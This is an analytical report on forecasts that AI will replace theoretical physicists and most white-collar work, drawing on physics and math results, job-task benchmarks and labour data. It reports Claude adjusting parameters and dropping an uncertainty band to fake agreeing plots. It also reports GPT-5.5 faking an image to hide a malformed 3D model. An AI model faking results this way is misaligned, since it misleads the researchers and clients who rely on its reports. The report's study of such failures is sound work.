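Physicists disagree about how much the proof matters. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) points out that it is only the first step of a Millennium Problem, a mathematical question with a million-dollar prize. Solving the full problem also requires proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. Few people had worked on proving that the theory exists, partly because it seemed too hard and partly because it wasn't urgent. Woit called the announcement a publicity stunt.

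Leading mathematical physicists had failed for decades to prove this result. But the proof doesn't give physicists a new idea about nature, and the committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. By 4gravitons' standard, the paper falls short of one by Witten, though perhaps more because of its writing than its mathematics.

A preprint by the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, who is spending a year at OpenAI, is closer to ordinary physics. Physicists can define the electromagnetic and strong forces precisely by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice. This is harder to do for the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. In 1998 Martin Lüscher solved part of the problem for a simpler class of theories. Craig proposed a way to extend Lüscher's method, and GPT-6 Astra led the proof,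 which covers the Standard Model.

Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions*, on his blog Not Even Wrong, calls the result "a modest advance", far from a full definition of the theory. He thinks AI has pushed forward an approach that researchers had largely abandoned for good reason, and that the real solution needs a deeper idea than current models can produce. This is a judgment of taste, and he may be wrong about the approach. But nobody has yet pointed to an AI paper that changed how physicists think about a problem, which is what Witten's admirers value in his papers.

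### How much did the AIs do alone?

At the end of 2025, AI still needed close supervision in physics. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz set out to produce a paper with Claude Opus 4.5 using only text prompts. He chose a problem that suited a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself. It involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The project was to correct the prediction at one point in the C-parameter's distribution where the usual approximations give nonsense.

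Schwartz first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and they all failed. He then had Claude work through a plan of 102 tasks. The paper went through more than 110 drafts and took two weeks instead of the usual year. Claude produced a professional-looking version in days, but Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree. In one plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty because the error band looked too wide, then smoothed the curve.

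The formula underlying the whole paper was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz took hours to establish this, though Claude could fix it after a short instruction. GPT and Gemini helped to check the calculations, but sometimes all three models missed the same terms. Schwartz concluded that expert checking was essential and that AI was "not doing end-to-end science yet". His frank account of the faked results is more persuasive because Anthropic, which makes Claude, published it.

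Nine months later, Claude did a much harder calculation with far less help. Matt von Hippel, who writes 4gravitons, had challenged AI companies to solve one of the big problems in his old field, scattering amplitudes, which give the probabilities of particle interactions. Anthropic staff asked Claude which problem it was most likely to solve. They gave it a one-sentence prompt to calculate a six-particle amplitude to nine loops, a very high level of precision, in a simplified relative of the theories that describe real forces.

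After that they mostly told Claude to keep going, once while they went to sleep. The run cost $1,000 to $2,000, and the physicist Lance Dixon validated the answer, according to Not Even Wrong. Claude seems to have used known methods, so the result is stronger evidence of autonomy than of originality. The two tasks are too different to measure progress by comparing them, but a physicist caught errors throughout the first and mainly had to check the answer in the second.

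Mathematics offers evidence of both. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found with no human input. It solves a basic logic problem, which is to decide whether a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, can all hold together. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and had built many other results on this assumption. The algorithm refutes it, and was a new idea of the sort that Clark had found missing in May.

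OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem was a larger effort. The problem was whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 autonomous agents, directed by OpenAI mathematicians, found a case where the equations do. The agents took 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof checker Lean confirmed the proof.

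It is less clear how independent the agents were. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the same problem with some help from AI. OpenAI says it began work after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with Alpöge. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the questions this raised about outsiders' unpublished research. Woit wants mathematicians to require a full record of how people used AI to reach a result, as experimental scientists do for their methods. Such a record would be especially useful for judging Kaplan's forecast, since a correct proof doesn't reveal who supplied the idea.

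OpenAI later released 722 papers, which it said a new model had produced from simple prompts on 4,000 open problems. That is about 18 papers per hundred problems, compared with two solutions per hundred in Clark's Erdős example, though the problems differ and Woit reports that some of the proofs are wrong. AI can now find important results in mathematics largely by itself when someone has already stated the problem exactly. Theoretical physicists often have to work out what the problem is, and there is much less evidence that AI can do their work by itself.

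### Would physicists be replaced?

Even if AI fully succeeded on quality and autonomy, that would not settle the third claim, because, as 4gravitons argued, funders and institutions decide how fast theorists lose their jobs.

Replacement could also come from outside universities. 4gravitons imagined wealthy enthusiasts funding AI physicists that fill the field with good papers until people have nothing left that they want to do. He expected this to happen unevenly, because the funders would choose topics they had heard of. The autumn's results fit that prediction quite well, since OpenAI pursued Millennium Problems. 4gravitons notes that AI makes such prestigious problems more tempting, because nobody has to spend a career becoming the right kind of expert first.

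So far AI has affected how theorists work more than whether they are employed. The particle physicist Sarah Demers told Quanta Magazine (2026) in September that theory was changing faster than the rest of her field, with language models "massively speeding up calculations". Woit has noticed a marked rise in the number of new theory papers. Students may be affected first. Schwartz was glad to give Claude the routine work, but he recognised that graduate students learn by doing it.

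The capability part of Kaplan's claim therefore looks plausible, but the replacement part looks doubtful. Even if AI were certain to write papers as good as Witten's by January 2029, the whole forecast would deserve 50% only if there were an even chance that AI had mostly replaced theorists by then. Universities rarely change that fast. But Kaplan may have meant only that AI would do most of the research, even if theorists kept their jobs, and 50% is much easier to defend on that reading.

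Neither outcome would refute a 50% forecast, but either would help to choose between forecasters. Suppose a sceptic gave the same event a 5% chance. If AI has mostly replaced theorists by January 2029, Kaplan gave that outcome ten times the probability the sceptic did. If it hasn't, the sceptic gave what happened a 95% chance and Kaplan gave it 50%, which favours the sceptic by a little less than two to one.

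## How much white-collar work can AI do, and how much is it doing?

Kaplan forecast in the Guardian that AI would be capable of "most white-collar work" by some time between December 2027 and December 2028. Few office workers do anything like theoretical physics, so the forecast is mainly about people who write contracts, prepare quotes and keep accounts. A year after the forecast, experts prefer AI's work to a professional's in one large test of such tasks, but in another test, AI fails about five projects in six. About one US employee in six uses AI every day, and productivity is growing at an ordinary pace.

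### Tests made from professional work

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, and the average task takes an expert seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet. As Epoch AI explains, an expert in the field compares the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

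Shortly before Kaplan's interview, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, put the top score in February 2026 at 74%, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro. It won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, so the experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's.

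That is a strong result, but it doesn't mean AI can do 74% of office work. Two equally good professionals would each beat the other about half the time. A slightly duller memo and a ruinous error also each count as one loss, though the error would matter far more to an employer.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks newer models by comparing them with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual formula for such ratings, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The ranking includes no human work, so it can't measure how far AI has pulled ahead of professionals.

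The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had already done for paying clients. The average project took 29 hours and cost $600. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI passed on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced the test that October. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, gives 16.1%.)

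Better test conditions probably explain part of the rise. The first AIs tested had one hour per project and few of the programs they needed. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its drafts. But the models have improved too, because Opus 4.8 worked under nearly the same conditions as Fable 5, with a smaller budget, and its work passed on only 8.3% of projects.

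The odds of success (passes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold in those nine months. At that pace, AI would succeed at half the projects around March 2027, and at half that pace, around October 2027. Both dates fall before Kaplan's window begins. But two data points are very weak evidence of a trend, and the projects AI still fails may be harder.

A 16% pass rate is also of limited use to a client. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it spent the full budget each time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, including the failed attempts, and the client would still have to sort the acceptable work from the failures.

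A third test, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task the AI must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law, working from a folder that also contains another client's files. Mercor refined its tasks to make them hard for AI, so the scores probably understate how much ordinary work in these professions AI could do.

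| Test | Where the tasks come from | Average time for a person | Who judges | Score around the interview | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals wrote them for the test | 7 hours | Experts in the field | 47.6% | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects | 29 hours | People taking the client's view | 2.5% | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Professionals wrote them for the test | 2 hours | An AI with a list of required facts | None | 30% (February 2026) |

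In February 2026 the best scores on the three tests were 74%, 30% and 4%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the AI has to produce. GDPval tasks mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. Remote Labor Index tasks require visual or audio work, such as animations, floor plans and music. Kaplan told physicists in 2024 that art and programming would be among the easiest work to automate. He was right about programming, but commercial design has been harder to automate, at least to a standard that clients accept.

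Scores also depend on who judges the work. When the Center for AI Safety replaced its human judges with an AI, GPT-5.5's score rose from 6.3% to 17.9%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still poor at using 3D software.

The Center for AI Safety also found that AI's success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. AI fails at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finishes some long ones in minutes. METR's time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder, so it is a poor way to predict when AI will master this kind of work.

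All three tests give the AI one set of instructions and one attempt. In an office, people ask clients what they want, fit the work to the company's policies and revise it after complaints. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even if AI scored very high, professionals would still be needed, but they would delegate work and check it, as programmers have begun to do.

### What "most" could mean

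Whether AI can do "most" intellectual work can depend on whether you count tasks, hours or jobs. Suppose an office has one claims clerk and four advisers, all working 40 hours a week. The clerk does 40 one-hour tasks, and AI can do all of them. Each adviser does 20 half-hour tasks that AI can do and five six-hour tasks that it can't.

| | Tasks per week | Hours per week | Whole jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
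| In the office | 140 | 200 | 5 |
| Within AI's ability | 120 | 80 | 1 |
| Share | 86% | 40% | 20% |

AI can do most of the tasks in this office, but less than half of the hours and only one of the jobs.

The example assumes that AI fails at the long tasks. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, made a similar point in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (January 2026), saying that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it. But complex tasks are not always long, as the freelance projects suggest, so in a real office the shares of tasks and hours that AI can do might be closer together than in the example.

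AI has the furthest to go when measured by whole jobs. McCrory pointed out in July that Claude doesn't handle every task in any single occupation listed in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of around 800 occupations. He was describing how people use Claude, so AI may be capable of more.

Measuring work in hours seems the fairest reading of Kaplan's words. Counting tasks gives a two-minute email the same weight as a week-long audit, and counting jobs excludes a whole occupation if AI can't do one of its duties.

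### How much do people use it?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily.

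The Census and Gallup figures are compatible, because most businesses are small and Gallup includes people who use AI as little as twice a year. Daily use is more relevant to Kaplan's forecasts, since someone who uses AI once a month is very unlikely to be giving it most of their work. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

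Anthropic is an extreme case. On the day the Guardian interview appeared, Anthropic (2025) published *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, based on an August survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They also said 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, so part of their heavy use was extra work.

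*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Code changes per engineer had risen about fivefold since December 2025.

These ratios don't mean that AI does six-sevenths of the work. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, far more than the 168 hours in a week. Someone in finance would need 43 hours. Much of this text must go unread, and nobody knows how much of it was worth producing.

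People have become the bottleneck. Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a human to respond, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. This roughly matches the future Brand and Burnham describe, in which AI carries out the tasks and people choose and check them.

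The company also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters began producing much more code, and engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge, the engineers chose when to start using agents, and the most eager or productive may have started first.

### Have jobs or output changed?

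In July 2026, McCrory wrote that he and his colleagues "don’t see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. His conclusion conflicts with Amodei's warnings about office jobs, so he was probably not just repeating the company's position.

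Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than 0.1% of US workers. Some of those companies may have wanted to cut staff anyway, and other companies may have replaced people with AI without saying so.

Unemployment rates by occupation can miss people who never get hired, because a graduate who can't find a first job in accounting isn't counted as an unemployed accountant. Using US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (March 2026) found no general rise in unemployment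 in exposed occupations, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people there.

In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude also reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%. Hiring managers there now look more for judgment and autonomy than for technical expertise. Hochstein, an engineer, finds this unsurprising but depressing, because an industry that stops hiring junior staff will eventually run out of senior staff.

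None of this has shown up clearly in national output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that US output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Suppose office work takes up 40% of all working hours and AI takes over half of it with no loss of output. The country would then produce the same amount in 80% of the hours, so output per hour would rise by 25%, or nearly 8% a year over three years. Actual growth is far below that, so replacement on anything like that scale has not begun.

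### Does the electricity argument make the forecast untestable?

Kaplan told physicists at CERN in 2024 that AI's small share of the economy was probably the most compelling objection to his view. His slide includes no answer to it.

Kaplan's remarks at Y Combinator a year later can serve as a reply to his own slide, though he didn't present them that way. When the interviewer asked where founders should build, he said electricity had taken a long time to adopt because making the best use of it meant changing how factories worked, not just replacing steam engines with electric motors. Earlier in the talk, he had said that AI was developing too quickly for companies to integrate it.

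The most valuable uses of AI at the companies Anthropic interviewed often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, which gives the analogy with electricity some support. But to use electricity, a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, whereas an office can switch to a better model on the day it comes out. Anthropic transformed its own work in about a year. Regulation, liability and habit may cause longer delays, but the analogy probably overstates how long companies need.

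By this argument, unchanged national statistics in December 2028 would not disprove Kaplan's forecast, since he could blame them on companies being slow to adopt AI. He also told the Y Combinator audience that he expected long-run economic trends such as GDP to continue, so steady growth would be little evidence against his forecast.

However, slow adoption can't explain why an AI fails when someone does use it. The forecast would be in doubt if, in late 2028, AI still lost blind comparisons with professionals on ordinary office work, including all the context and revisions it involves. Companies that have already reorganised, such as Anthropic, provide another test. If Anthropic's staff still have to do or correct most of the work themselves by then, the electricity argument won't explain why.

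Freelance work offers a further check, because a client who buys one animation can switch to AI without reorganizing a business. If AI passed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index but clients kept paying people for the same work, that would suggest the judges were missing something clients care about.

### What do other forecasters expect?

Kaplan's colleagues mostly share his optimism. In the survey by Sacher et al., Anthropic's staff were much more likely than US workers to think that AI would soon be able to do most of their own job. On average, staff thought AI could handle 75% of their working hours by 2030, while US workers thought it could handle 28% of theirs, according to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

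The workers were answering about their own jobs, and many of them are nurses, drivers or builders, so their answers are not a forecast about white-collar work. Their 28% is well below half, and 2030 is later than Kaplan's window, but the comparison exaggerates how much the two groups disagree.

The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now, but differed more in their experience of using it. 59% of staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Even the lower figure is about twice the usual US rate. Kaplan's remark about GDP fits poorly with the growth implied by his colleagues' answers.

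Outside experts gave much later dates, but for a harder milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047.

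Kaplan's forecast was about "most" work, while the panel had to consider every occupation and a standard that only one professional in ten reaches. The panel also answered in April and May, before Fable 5's results on freelance projects. Both forecasts could be right if AI masters most office work by 2028 and then takes two decades to master the rest. But if the panel had expected AI to reach Kaplan's milestone that soon, it would probably have chosen an earlier date for its own.
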